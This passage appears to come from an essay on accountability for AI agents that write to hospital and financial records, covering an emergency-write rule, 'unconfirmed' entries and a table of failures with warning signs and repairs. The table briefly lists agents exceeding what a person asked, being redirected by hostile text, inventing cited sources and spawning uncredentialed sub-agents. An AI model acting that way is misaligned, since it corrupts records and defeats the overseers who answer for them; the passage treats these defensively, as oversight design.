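If the agent is wrong one time in ten, it should act unless W is more than nine times D. For the allergy warning, D could be a death, while W is usually the use of a second-choice antibiotic. The test gives much weaker support for stopping a blood thinner. Stopping one may prevent a bleed if the patient is taking two, but it may lead to a stroke if the patient is left with none, so the agent should raise an alarm and leave the medication list unchanged. The hospital also needs to measure p in emergencies, which is hard because they are rare.

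A person can still be accountable for an entry that an agent writes in an emergency. Hospitals already let nurses take some urgent drugs from a dispensing cabinet before a pharmacist reviews the order, and they check those cases afterwards. Similarly, a named doctor could approve an emergency protocol for agents in advance. The agent would mark its entry "unconfirmed", and the clinician on call would have to confirm or remove it within, say, an hour.

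The drawback is that unconfirmed entries tend to stay in the record. About one in ten US patients has a penicillin allergy on record, and most of them turn out not to be allergic when doctors test them. An auditor should therefore look for unconfirmed entries past their deadline and for a rising share of writes that agents label as emergencies. In finance, a protocol could let an agent hold a suspicious payment overnight, since the treasurer can release it in the morning, but it shouldn't let the agent send a payment.

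### Failures, warning signs and repairs

The last column marks the failures that no credential can fix.

| Failure | Warning sign | Repair | Can a credential fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schedule or event starts the agent | The token's subject is not in the staff directory | A named owner and an end date for each job | Yes, once someone owns the job |
| Programs share a service account | One login is active on several machines | A login for each agent, and a requester recorded for each task | Yes |
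| The agent uses a person's session | Entries appear too fast or while the person is away | A separate login for the agent | Yes |
| A sub-agent starts outside the credential system | Model usage exceeds what the listed agents could explain | Credentials at creation, time limits and shutdown signals | Only if systems refuse agents without one |
| The log is split between vendors or platforms | Nobody can reconstruct a randomly chosen entry | Signed logs, which the vendor supplies with each write | Partly, if the vendor cooperates |
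| The chain branches and rejoins | The entry relies on another person's job | A co-signed graph, and one person who answers for the result | Partly |
| The authoriser has left or lost authority | Entries postdate the departure or withdrawal | A check before each write, and a successor who accepts the job | Yes, for new entries |
| The agent exceeds what the person meant | The change has no counterpart in the request | Limits on combined actions, and approval of the exact change | **No** |
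| Hostile text redirects the agent | An unrequested change follows an outside document | Fixed fields between agents, and a separate check on writes | **No** |
| An agent invented the source | An agent created the cited file | Checking the source itself | **No** |
| The named human is fictitious | Nobody has checked the person's identity | Identity checks before issuing a login | **No** |
| Principals conflict | An outside request became an entry without a decision | Separate records of the request and the decision | **No** |
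| Waiting for a person would do harm | Unconfirmed entries pass their deadline | A protocol with a named owner, and prompt confirmation | **No** |
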